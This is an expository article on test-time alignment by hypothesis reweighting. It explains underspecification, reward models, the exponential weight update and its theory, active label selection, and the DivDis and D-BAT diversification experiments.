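# Test-time alignment by reweighting hypotheses when training data underspecify the desired behaviour

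## Underspecified training data and the choice among hypotheses

Test-time alignment by hypothesis reweighting adapts a trained machine-learning model to a particular user or task. Developers train the model to learn several candidate rules at once. After training, they keep its parameters fixed and use a few labelled examples to decide how much each rule should count in the model's predictions. The approach suits cases in which more than one rule fits the training data.

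Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) give a simple example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In a set of training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier can label all of these photographs correctly either by recognising the animal or by responding only to the background. The two kinds of classifier label a cow in a desert differently, so the correct label for one such photograph is enough to choose between them.

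Real image classifiers fail in roughly this way. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. For cows on an alpine pasture it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for one beach scene its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. They also trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from the camera locations in its training set and 41% of those from new locations in the same region. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, used a thought experiment about cows and camels in which most, but not all, of the cows stand on grass. Even a few exceptions make the background rule slightly worse than the animal rule on the training set. Without exceptions, the training set gives no reason to prefer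 either rule.

### What underspecification is

A *hypothesis*, in this setting, is one candidate rule consistent with the training data. *Underspecification* is the state in which several hypotheses fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. Lee, Yao and Finn put this as a set. If L(f) is the expected error of a rule f on the distribution that produced the training data, the near-optimal rules are

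F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε },

where F is everything the model could learn and ε is a small number. The standard check on a trained model is its score on held-out examples, which come from the same distribution as the training data. Every rule in F^ε passes that check by definition, so the check cannot separate them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) popularized the term "underspecification" in machine learning with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They apply it to the whole procedure of training and validating a model, which they call a pipeline. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a shorter account for general readers, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe it as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. Statisticians use related terms, which *Resolving Predictive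 Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) explains. A "Rashomon set" is a set of equally accurate models, and "predictive multiplicity" is their disagreement about the same cases.

More training data resolves underspecification only if it includes cases that distinguish the hypotheses. A million more examples of cows on grass would leave both classifiers with perfect scores. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days therefore gives the same early growth as a β of 0.4 per day with a D of 5 days. Counting early cases more carefully won't distinguish such pairs, but later cases or separate evidence on how long patients stay infectious would. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, two pairs that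 fit the early cases identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

Underspecification also differs from label noise, which limits the accuracy that any rule can reach. In the cow example, every label is correct and two rules reach 100%.

Underspecification can also be confused with a wrong objective, where the rule that scores best in training is an undesired one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have rested on information missing from the image, so the best-scoring predictor had to use them. When the pipeline is underspecified, a good rule is among the best-scoring ones, but nothing ensures that the pipeline returns it. Retraining is a practical way to distinguish the two problems, because a wrong objective should produce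 the same defect in every run, while an underspecified pipeline should produce defects that vary between runs.

### The study by D'Amour and colleagues

D'Amour and colleagues based their study on that test. They kept the model design and training data fixed and, in most cases, changed only the random seed, which sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. After confirming that the resulting predictors had nearly equal held-out scores, they ran stress tests, which evaluate predictors on inputs chosen to reveal what each predictor relies on.

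In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, were trained on ImageNet photographs. Their held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. When the same photographs were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's held-out accuracy did not reliably predict how well it would classify the pixelated photographs.

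Most of the damage was common to all 50 copies. The average network lost 56 points on pixelated images, while the spread between copies was only 2.4 points. The spread was much narrower on some other tests, at 0.3 points for brightened images. The variation between seeds therefore shows that robustness to pixelation is underspecified, but it explains little of the overall loss. D'Amour and colleagues consider varying the seed a conservative probe and conjecture that varying other arbitrary choices, such as the learning rate, would reveal a far larger set of equivalent predictors.

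Their language case is more striking, I think it fair to say, because the stress test there concerns which rule a predictor follows.

They trained BERT, Google's 2018 language model, five times from scratch with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a model's parameters. All 100 predictors scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which grammar and meaning settle the answer, and measured how closely each predictor's choices followed the real share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed changed reliance on gender about as much as changing the model's design.

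These models are old and small by present standards. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in seed. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement remained weaker on rare words and content words. Greater size may narrow the differences between seeds, although similar next-word probabilities do not guarantee similar behaviour under a stress test.

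### From photographs to preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers train a *reward model* on many such choices to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. It is usually a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number, as *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes. Developers use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several of its answers.

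The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model. If answers y and y′ to a prompt x have scores r(x, y) and r(x, y′), the probability that a person prefers y is

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

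Training data usually pool many people's choices without recording who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users come from high-income families and prefer other content, while the other 20% prefer the grant information, the pooled probability of preferring the grant information is 0.2, which corresponds to a score gap of about −1.4. The reward model therefore ranks the grant information lower for everybody, including the students who need it.

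With more than two answers, the pooling follows a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the scores rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating another answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that this rule favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others reject.

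The same formula can be read in two ways. A probability of 70% can describe one person who chooses an answer 70% of the time, or a population in which 70% always choose that answer and 30% always choose the other. Single, anonymous comparisons fit both readings. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) builds on the second, in which the average combines several definite preferences.

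*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that a reward model trained on pooled data cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split. In theory the formula can distinguish them, since agreement should produce a large reward gap and an even split a gap near zero. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) supports the claim in practice, reporting that reward models gave disputed pairs gaps similar to those of undisputed pairs, even after training on every annotator's label. A gap of zero is also ambiguous, since it could mean either that people are divided or that they are indifferent.

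The comparison with cows and camels is inexact. Both classifiers fit the photographs perfectly, whereas a rule that suited the low-income students would contradict four fifths of the recorded choices about the grant, so it is not near-optimal for the pooled data. The two cases are more alike when disputed questions make up a small part of the data, because rules that differ only on those questions then have nearly the same total error. Experiments would have to show whether a trained model contains such minority rules.

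Reward models are underspecified in the original sense. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 of them per task and model size, varying only the seeds. At the largest size in this comparison, accuracy on held-out judgements of summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some disagreements may be harmless, since several of the 16 could be equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the winning answers markedly lower than did the model that had picked them, which is more worrying.

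### Several hypotheses in one model

An *ensemble* is a set of models, or of heads on one model, trained on the same task. A *head* is a small output network attached to a shared model. Each head makes its own prediction and represents one hypothesis. Heads add few parameters. When Lee, Williams and colleagues added 100 of them to a two-billion-parameter reward model, its size increased by 0.03%.

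Ensembles usually average their members' predictions equally. That works well when the members make unrelated mistakes, but averaging an animal classifier with a background classifier gives no clear answer for a cow in a desert. D'Amour and colleagues had already warned that averaging near-optimal predictors may not beat carefully choosing one. Developers could instead fine-tune the model for each user or use *few-shot prompting*, which places labelled examples in the model's input without training on them.

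Reweighting has two stages. In the first, developers train heads that all fit the training data but differ on other inputs. DivDis, an earlier method from *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains the heads to disagree on new, unlabelled inputs. HyRe (Hypothesis Reweighting), by Lee, Williams and colleagues, gives each head a different fixed random component and relies on that to make their predictions differ.

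The second stage happens at test time and needs an *adaptation set*, a few labelled examples from the *target distribution* (the inputs and labels of the user or domain the model must now serve). HyRe starts with equal weights on all heads and shifts weight towards those that make fewer errors on these examples. A labelled image of a cow in a desert shifts weight from the background head to the animal head, but a cow on grass shifts none because both heads classify it correctly. If every head had learned the background rule, no labelled example would let HyRe recover the animal rule.

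## Theory of the weight update

HyRe converts each head's mistakes on the adaptation set into a weight. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, the HyRe paper under another title, give head k of K heads the weight

w_k = exp(−L_k / τ) / Σ_i exp(−L_i / τ).

L_k is the head's total loss on the adaptation set. The sum in the denominator runs over all K heads, so the weights add up to 1. The *temperature* τ is a positive number, which Lee and colleagues set to 1. For classification they use 0–1 error, so L_k is the number of examples that head k gets wrong. A reward-model head gets a comparison wrong if it scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. For regression they use squared error. The combined prediction for a new input x is the weighted sum f_w(x) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x).

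### The algorithm step by step

1. Give every head the weight 1/K.
2. Take a labelled example from the target distribution, or pick an unlabelled one and ask for its label.
3. Run the example through the shared model once, which yields the predictions of all K heads, and add each head's error to its total.
4. Recompute the weights from the totals.
5. Repeat until the labels run out, then use the weighted sum for all new inputs.

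The published algorithm counts correct answers instead of errors and adds a constant, called the prior weight, to every head's count. Neither detail affects the result, because the number of correct answers is the number of examples minus the number of errors, and any constant added to every exponent cancels in the division.

Suppose three heads make 0, 2 and 4 errors on five examples. At τ = 1 the exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to 1.154. Dividing by that total gives weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Other temperatures give quite different weights for the same errors:

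| Errors out of five | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

At τ = 1, each extra error divides a head's weight relative to the others by e (about 2.7). If L_k were an average rather than a total, a perfect head could never have more than e times the weight of a head that is always wrong, however many labels the user supplied.

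With many heads, the shift in weight is smaller than the example suggests. Suppose one of 100 heads gets all five examples right and the other 99 each get two wrong. The perfect head then gets a weight of only 0.07. If the other 99 got all five wrong, its weight would still be only 0.60, the most any one of 100 heads can reach after five labels at τ = 1. With a handful of labels, HyRe is therefore usually a mixture of many heads, weighted towards the better ones.

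### Averaging rival hypotheses

Equal weights can favour an answer that no head scores highest. For example, a reward model might have two heads, one suited to users who want brief answers and one to users who want detail. The first head scores a brief, a medium and a detailed answer at 10, 6 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 6 and 10. The equally weighted averages are 5, 6 and 5, so the medium answer wins. This is a reasonable hedge when nothing is known about the user. Once the user has picked a brief answer over a detailed one, the second head has one error and the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. The scores are then 7.3, 6 and 2.7, so the brief answer wins.

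If the second head's scores in this example were ten times as large, the detailed answer would still win after the update, because the weights multiply raw scores. Error counts do not reflect the size of a head's scores, so the weights control influence properly only when the heads score on similar scales.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with three heads that each give five inputs a probability of "yes":

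| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Head B | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Head C | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Equal average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The average prediction is 0.50 on every input, even though two of the three heads make confident, opposite predictions on each of the first four. If a user labels input 1 "yes", and a prediction of 0.50 counts as half an error, the weights of A, B and C become 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The prediction for input 3 then rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the prediction for input 2 falls to 0.34, although the user labelled neither. Reweighting generalizes from few examples in this way, by using the agreement between a head's answers on different inputs.

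### The update as generalised Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood (the probability the hypothesis assigned to the observed data) and rescales the products to add up to 1. A count of errors does not obviously supply a likelihood. *A general framework for updating belief distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2016) replaced the likelihood with exp(−loss), so that any loss function can be used in the update. HyRe applies this formula to its K heads, each with a prior of 1/K.

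They derive the formula in two ways. The first treats the choice of weights as an optimization problem. Let π_k be the prior weights and ν_k any candidate weights, and minimize

J(ν) = Σ_k ν_k L_k + τ Σ_k ν_k ln(ν_k / π_k).

The first term is the heads' average loss under the candidate weights. The second is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the candidate weights have moved from the prior. It is zero if they have not moved and positive otherwise. Now write Z = Σ_k π_k exp(−L_k/τ) and w_k = π_k exp(−L_k/τ) / Z. Collecting terms gives

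J(ν) = τ Σ_k ν_k ln(ν_k / w_k) − τ ln Z.

Z does not depend on ν, and the remaining sum is the KL divergence between ν and w, which is smallest when ν = w. When π_k = 1/K, these are HyRe's weights. In the example where the heads make 0, 2 and 4 errors and τ = 1, equal weights give J = 2.00, putting all the weight on the head with no errors gives J = 1.10, and HyRe's weights give J = 0.96.

Without the KL term, the minimum would put all the weight on the head with the fewest errors, even if it led by a single example. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove more generally that when mixtures of options are ranked purely by expected utility, some single option is always at least as good as any mixture. Spreading weight over several heads therefore needs a further justification, such as the KL penalty for moving away from the prior.

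The second derivation starts from five requirements:

- Updating on two examples in turn gives the same weights as updating on both at once.
- Dropping some hypotheses before the update gives the same result as dropping them afterwards.
- A larger loss lowers a hypothesis's weight.
- A loss that is the same for every hypothesis leaves the weights alone.
- Adding a constant to every loss makes no difference.

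Bissiri and colleagues prove that these conditions lead to the exponential formula for three hypotheses, and they extend the argument to any countable number. The main step uses the fact that losses add up over examples while the factors from successive updates multiply, so the function g that turns a loss into a factor must satisfy g(a + b) = g(a)g(b). The only decreasing functions that do so are exponentials.

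The requirements rule out some natural alternatives, such as making the weights proportional to the number of correct answers. Under that rule, the three heads above, with 5, 3 and 1 correct, would get weights of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. Adding five easy examples that every head gets right would change the weights to 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. The added examples don't distinguish between the heads, yet they pull the weights back towards equality, whereas under the exponential rule they have no effect.

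### What the axioms leave open

Lee and colleagues infer from this result that their update is "the only rational one" given the prior and the data, which is too strong because the function exp(−c × loss) meets all five requirements for every positive c. The axioms therefore determine the form of the rule but not its strength. Since c is 1/τ, every column of the temperature table is equally coherent. Bissiri and colleagues state their theorem with c = 1, but they later say that the loss can be multiplied by an arbitrary factor and devote a section to choosing it.

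The scale of the loss is a free choice because losses have no natural unit. As *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) explains, a probability density must integrate to 1, whereas a loss can be as large or as small as its designer likes. With squared error, for example, recording lengths in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every loss by 10,000, which turns a slight preference for one head into near certainty.

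Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set the factor but recommend none in particular. An analyst can decide in advance how far a given difference in loss should shift belief, or match the spread of the updated distribution to a conventional confidence interval. Another method balances the expected loss against the information in the prior. It gives c = 0 when the prior is uniform, as it is in HyRe, and they advise against using it in that case. Cross-validation, the common choice elsewhere, has little data to use when a user supplies five labels. Developers would therefore have to tune the temperature on other users or datasets. Lee and colleagues compared temperatures on benchmarks and found that 1 worked well.

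A test in McAlinn and Takanashi's paper leads to a more satisfying answer for 0–1 error. They distinguish a genuine belief, derived from a probability model of the data, from weights that merely form a good decision rule under a chosen loss. An exponential update is a genuine belief only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to a scale factor τ and a term that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The loss meets this condition when the sum of exp(−loss/τ) over all the data that could have occurred is finite and the same for every hypothesis.

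HyRe's classification rule, which uses zero–one error, is ordinary Bayesian inference. For a yes-or-no question, a head that gives a definite answer has loss 0 on one possible label and loss 1 on the other, so exp(−loss/τ) summed over both labels is 1 + exp(−1/τ) for every head. Dividing by this total therefore leaves the heads' relative weights unchanged, and it gives a probability model in which the label matches the correct head's answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1/τ)) and contradicts it otherwise. At τ = 1, the model describes a user who agrees with the correct head on 73% of examples and departs from it at random on the other 27%.

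The temperature therefore reflects how often the best head is expected to contradict the user's labels. Someone who expects this 10% of the time should set τ to about 0.46, and τ = 5 corresponds to an expected 45%. The model is crude because real heads fail on particular kinds of input, so their errors are not independent, and because a user may not match any single head. The equivalence also fails if an undecided head is counted as half wrong, as in the five-input example above. At τ = 1, that head's total is 1.21, against 1.37 for the decided ones, so the update fails the test.

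### Why 0–1 error is more stable than log loss

The obvious alternative to 0–1 error is log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that a head gave to the correct label. If the heads' probabilities were trustworthy, log loss would be the better choice, because updating with it is standard Bayesian inference and fixes the scale of the update. Log loss also uses more information, since two heads that gave the correct label 51% and 99% have the same 0–1 error on that example but different log losses.

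Log loss has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can change which head the update favours. Suppose head A gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on four examples and 0.001 on the fifth, while head B gives it 0.4 on all five. Head A is right on four of the five examples and head B on none. Their log losses are 7.1 and 4.6, so at τ = 1 the update favours head B by about 12 to 1. With 0–1 error, their losses are 1 and 5, and the update favours head A by about 55 to 1.

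With 0–1 error, no single example can change the ratio of two heads' weights by more than a factor of exp(1/τ), or 2.7 at the default temperature. If a user mislabels an example by accident, the right head therefore loses little weight. This limit is useful because heads that fit the training data equally well may be badly overconfident on a new distribution, and five adaptation examples are too few to reveal which ones are. 0–1 error has no useful gradient, so it is unsuitable for ordinary training, but HyRe only needs to count each head's errors. Lee and colleagues found that HyRe was more accurate with 0–1 error than with log loss on the three datasets where they compared the two.

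### Where more labels lead

As labels accumulate, the gap between two heads' total errors grows in proportion to the difference in their error rates. If the error rates differ by 5 percentage points, the better head's weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 after 20 labels and about 22,000 after 200, assuming the gap matches its expected size. In the long run, the head with the lowest error rate gets all the weight, unless several heads tie for the lowest.

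Lee and colleagues write instead that HyRe converges to "the optimal weighting over ensemble members". This is the same as converging to a single head only when the optimal weighting uses one head, and their own results suggest that it often doesn't. On RewardBench, a collection of datasets for testing reward models, one of their two-billion-parameter ensembles reached 91.8% with its best single head and 93.1% with its best weighting. They used the test labels to find both, and a weighting of 100 heads can fit those labels much more closely than a choice of one head can, so part of the gap may be overfitting.

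A small constructed case shows that the difference can matter. Three heads answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong on a different third of the inputs. Since only one head errs on any input, an equal vote is always right. Suppose HyRe then reweights the heads with τ = 1, using the labels of five randomly drawn inputs. If the heads make 1, 2 and 2 errors on these inputs, the first head gets a weight of 0.58 and outvotes the other two combined, so the weighted vote is wrong on a third of all inputs. One head gets a majority of the weight in 74% of draws. The vote remains always right only if two heads tie for the fewest errors.

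With 100 heads the damage would be milder, since a single head can't gain most of the weight so easily. But when the heads are imperfect versions of one hypothesis and their mistakes cancel, moving weight to the best head loses the benefit of averaging.

### Can theory explain success with five labels?

The same rule appears in the theory of online prediction, where it is called exponential weights, a connection that Bissiri and colleagues point out. A forecaster listens to K experts for T rounds. In each round the forecaster sets the experts' weights from their past losses, and then everyone learns the new losses, which lie between 0 and 1. Write η = 1/τ. The forecaster's *regret* is the sum over rounds of the weighted average loss, minus the total loss L* of the best expert. For any sequence of losses whatever,

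regret ≤ ln K / η + ηT / 8.

The proof tracks W_t = Σ_k exp(−η × expert k's loss up to round t), which starts at W_0 = K. The final value W_T is at least exp(−ηL*), because the best expert alone contributes that much. In each round, W_t / W_{t−1} is the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, implies that the logarithm of this average is at most −η times the weighted average loss, plus η²/8. Summing this inequality over all rounds and comparing the result with the lower limit on W_T gives the bound.

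The theorem does not explain why HyRe works with five labels. For 100 heads, five examples and η = 1, the bound is 4.61 + 0.63 = 5.23 errors, which is more than the five errors that are possible. The best choice of η, about 2.7, lowers the bound only to 3.4. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 per example would take about 230 labels, again with the best choice of η. The bound also applies to the labelled examples in the order they arrive, and not directly to new inputs.

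Redundancy among the heads is a more likely explanation. If m of the 100 heads behave exactly like the best one, W_T is at least m times exp(−ηL*), and ln K in the bound shrinks to ln(K/m). When half of the heads share the best behaviour, the bound for five examples falls to 1.3 errors. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. Five yes-or-no labels have only 32 possible outcomes, so they can't single out one of 100 unrelated hypotheses even if every label is correct, but they can be enough to distinguish between a few broad groups.

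A second theoretical result comes from DivDis, which selects one head outright. Lee, Yao and Finn consider N heads whose best member has an error rate lower than the runner-up's by Δ. They show that the head with the fewest errors on m randomly chosen labels is the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ².

Selection can fail only if some head's measured error rate is off by at least Δ/2. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of that to 2 exp(−mΔ²/2) for each head. Multiplying by N and solving for m gives the formula.

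At 95% confidence, the formula gives 36 labels for picking the better of two heads that differ by 50 points, and 877 if they differ by 10. For 100 heads, the figures are 67 and 1,659. The number of heads matters much less than the gap because the formula depends only on its logarithm. When the gap is tiny, the number of labels becomes enormous, even though picking the second-best head would do little harm.

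Lee, Yao and Finn call m the required number of labels, but their proof shows only that m labels are enough. Fewer often suffice. Suppose one of two heads is perfect and the other errs on half of all inputs. The second head has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five random labels right, so five labels identify the perfect head with 97% probability. By the same reasoning, 11 labels identify one perfect head among 100 with about 95% probability if the other 99 each err half the time. Very few labels are enough only when the gaps in accuracy are large or many heads agree with one another.

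### Choosing which examples to label

Labelling random examples is wasteful when the hypotheses rarely disagree. If two heads differ on 5% of inputs, five random examples have a 77% chance of including none of those inputs, which leaves the weights unchanged.

DivDis therefore ranks the unlabelled inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions lie, adding up the distances over all pairs of heads, and asks for labels on the top few. HyRe can choose one input at a time and recompute the weights after each answer. One of its criteria is the entropy of the combined prediction. For a combined probability p of "yes", the entropy in bits is

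H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The other criterion is BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It subtracts the average entropy of the individual heads:

BALD(x) = H(Σ_k w_k f_k(x)) − Σ_k w_k H(f_k(x)).

The five-input table shows why the subtraction helps. All five averages are one half, so every input has an entropy of 1 bit and the first criterion scores them equally. On each of inputs 1 to 4, two heads are certain and one is undecided, so the average individual entropy is a third of a bit and the BALD score is two thirds. On input 5 every head is undecided, so the BALD score is 0 and a label would reveal nothing about which head to trust. Lee and colleagues compare the failure of plain entropy to the "noisy TV problem", in which a learner keeps returning to something unpredictable because its uncertainty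 never goes away. For regression they use the weighted variance of the heads' predictions. In their experiments the choice of criterion made little difference.

BALD fits HyRe's update imperfectly. Two heads that give "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 have a BALD score close to zero, yet either label would count as a full error for one of them. Choosing examples actively also violates the DivDis bound's assumption of a random sample from the target distribution. A head could outperform the others on the most contested inputs, which may be unusual, but do worse than them on ordinary inputs, where it disagrees with them less sharply.

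### Coverage and intent

None of these results guarantees that some weighting of the heads produces the desired behaviour. HyRe's weights are never negative, so if all the heads score one answer above another, every weighting of them does too. A label that contradicts all the heads leaves the weights unchanged. The regret and head-selection bounds are both relative to the best available head, so they hold even if that head is useless.

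Coverage does not require any single head to be always correct, since a mixture can be right where each of its members sometimes fails, as in the three-way vote. However, HyRe may not find that mixture. A developer can detect poor coverage from the lowest total loss, but not from the weights, which depend only on differences between the heads' losses. If the best of 100 heads gets three of five examples wrong, some head still receives the largest weight, and a developer who looks only at the weights could mistake it for a match. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the heads cover the new domain's main behaviours, and that they have no general guarantee against all the heads learning the same function.

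The weight update also treats each label as evidence of what the user wants. Someone who picks the shorter answer in five comparisons may like brevity in general, or may have been reading on a phone that day. If the heads that favour short answers gain weight, they keep it for the next legal question, where the same person might want every detail. The adaptation set is a small training set, and like any other it can underspecify the desired behaviour. Lee and colleagues add that an adversary could supply examples chosen to steer the model towards harmful preferences. More labels help against random mistakes, which the 27% noise model allows for, but not against a labeller who consistently applies the wrong criterion, because that labeller produces the same labels, and hence the same weights, as a user who really wants it.

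## Classification experiments with a planted ambiguity

Reweighting can only choose among behaviours the heads already have, so its success depends on whether training gives them different ones. Researchers test this by planting an ambiguity. They build a training set in which two rules give every example the same label, and a test set in which the rules often disagree. Because they know both rules in advance, they can check which one each head has learned, which is rarely possible with real preference data.

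One such dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, every 0 is paired with a car and every 1 with a truck. At test time, the pairings are random and the correct label depends only on the vehicle. A network that uses only the digit therefore gets every training image right and half of the test images wrong.

Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the original training set, most birds appear on the matching background. Lee, Yao and Finn removed the exceptions to make a fully correlated version, Waterbirds-CC. Researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy across the four pairings of bird and background in the test set. A classifier that uses only the background scores close to zero, compared with 50% for random guessing,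 because it mislabels almost every waterbird on land.

### Why ordinary ensembles find the same rule

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a network on MNIST-CIFAR in the usual way and got a test accuracy of 50.0%, which is what a network that ignored the vehicle would be expected to get. They also trained on handwritten digits whose colour always matched their value. When the colours were random at test time, accuracy was 12.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. They attribute such results to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient-based training to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the labels, even if a more complex feature predicts them equally well.

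The size of the training corrections suggests why. With log loss and two possible labels, the correction to a network's score has size 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. At a probability of 0.5 the correction is 0.5, but at 0.99 it is only 0.01. Once the network has reached 0.99 by using the digit, almost no error remains from which it could learn about vehicles. Another random seed changes the starting point, but digits are still easier to learn than vehicles, so the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to learn the same rule.

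On Waterbirds-CC, an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using labels from the target distribution to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so the two networks differed little. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads.

Ensemble members can also learn the same mix of features. When Lee, Yao and Finn trained networks independently on a toy task with three input dimensions, each network used all three about equally. DivDis heads came much closer to relying on one dimension each.

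### DivDis and statistical independence

DivDis trains its heads on labelled training examples and, at the same time, on unlabelled examples from the target distribution. Its loss is

Σ_i CE(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i KL(p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y)),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms. The first term is each head's log loss on the training labels, which keeps every head accurate. The second is the *mutual information* between each pair of heads on the unlabelled examples. It measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

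MI(f_i, f_j) = Σ_{a,b} p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs on which head i predicts a and head j predicts b. The third term keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix p(y), often that of the training set. Without it, a head could reduce the mutual information to zero by giving every unlabelled input the same label.

Lee, Yao and Finn chose mutual information over plain disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to a digit-based head still relies on the digit. If each of two heads answers "yes" half of the time, their mutual information is 0.69 whether they always agree or always disagree, because either answer determines the other. It falls to zero when they agree on half of the inputs, as the digit rule and the vehicle rule do under random pairing. In a toy task with points on a plane, the two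 heads first learned similar functions from the labelled data and then diverged as the mutual information fell.

Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on four fully correlated tasks. Two use CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and one uses MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO, an earlier method, concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss.

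| Task | Intended rule | Planted shortcut | Guessing | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Bird | Background | 50.0 | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA, first pair | Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 50.0 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA, second pair | "Attractive" label | Smile | 50.0 | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 33.3 | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

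Lee, Yao and Finn acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Group DRO needs some training examples that break the correlation, and this training set has none. DivDis also uses unlabelled target data, plus 16 target labels to choose a head. The results show that the intended rule can be learned from such data, but they are weak evidence of how DivDis compares with a method given the same information. In a fairer test, DivDis needed fewer target labels than two methods that trained on them.

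On MNIST-CIFAR, DivDis exceeded 75%, and one label was enough to identify the better head. The head-selection bound would require many more labels, but one was enough here because it was for an input on which the heads disagree.

### D-BAT and outright disagreement

D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, pushes for as much disagreement as possible. It trains one network normally and keeps it fixed. It then trains a second network to fit the training labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled inputs. If the two networks give "yes" probabilities of p₁ and p₂, the penalty on an unlabelled input is

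−ln [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ].

The bracket is the probability that the two answers differ if each is drawn independently. When both networks give "yes" a probability of 0.99, the bracket is about 0.02 and the penalty is 3.9. If the second network gives 0.01 instead, the penalty drops to 0.02. Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both networks together was unstable, so they train them in turn.

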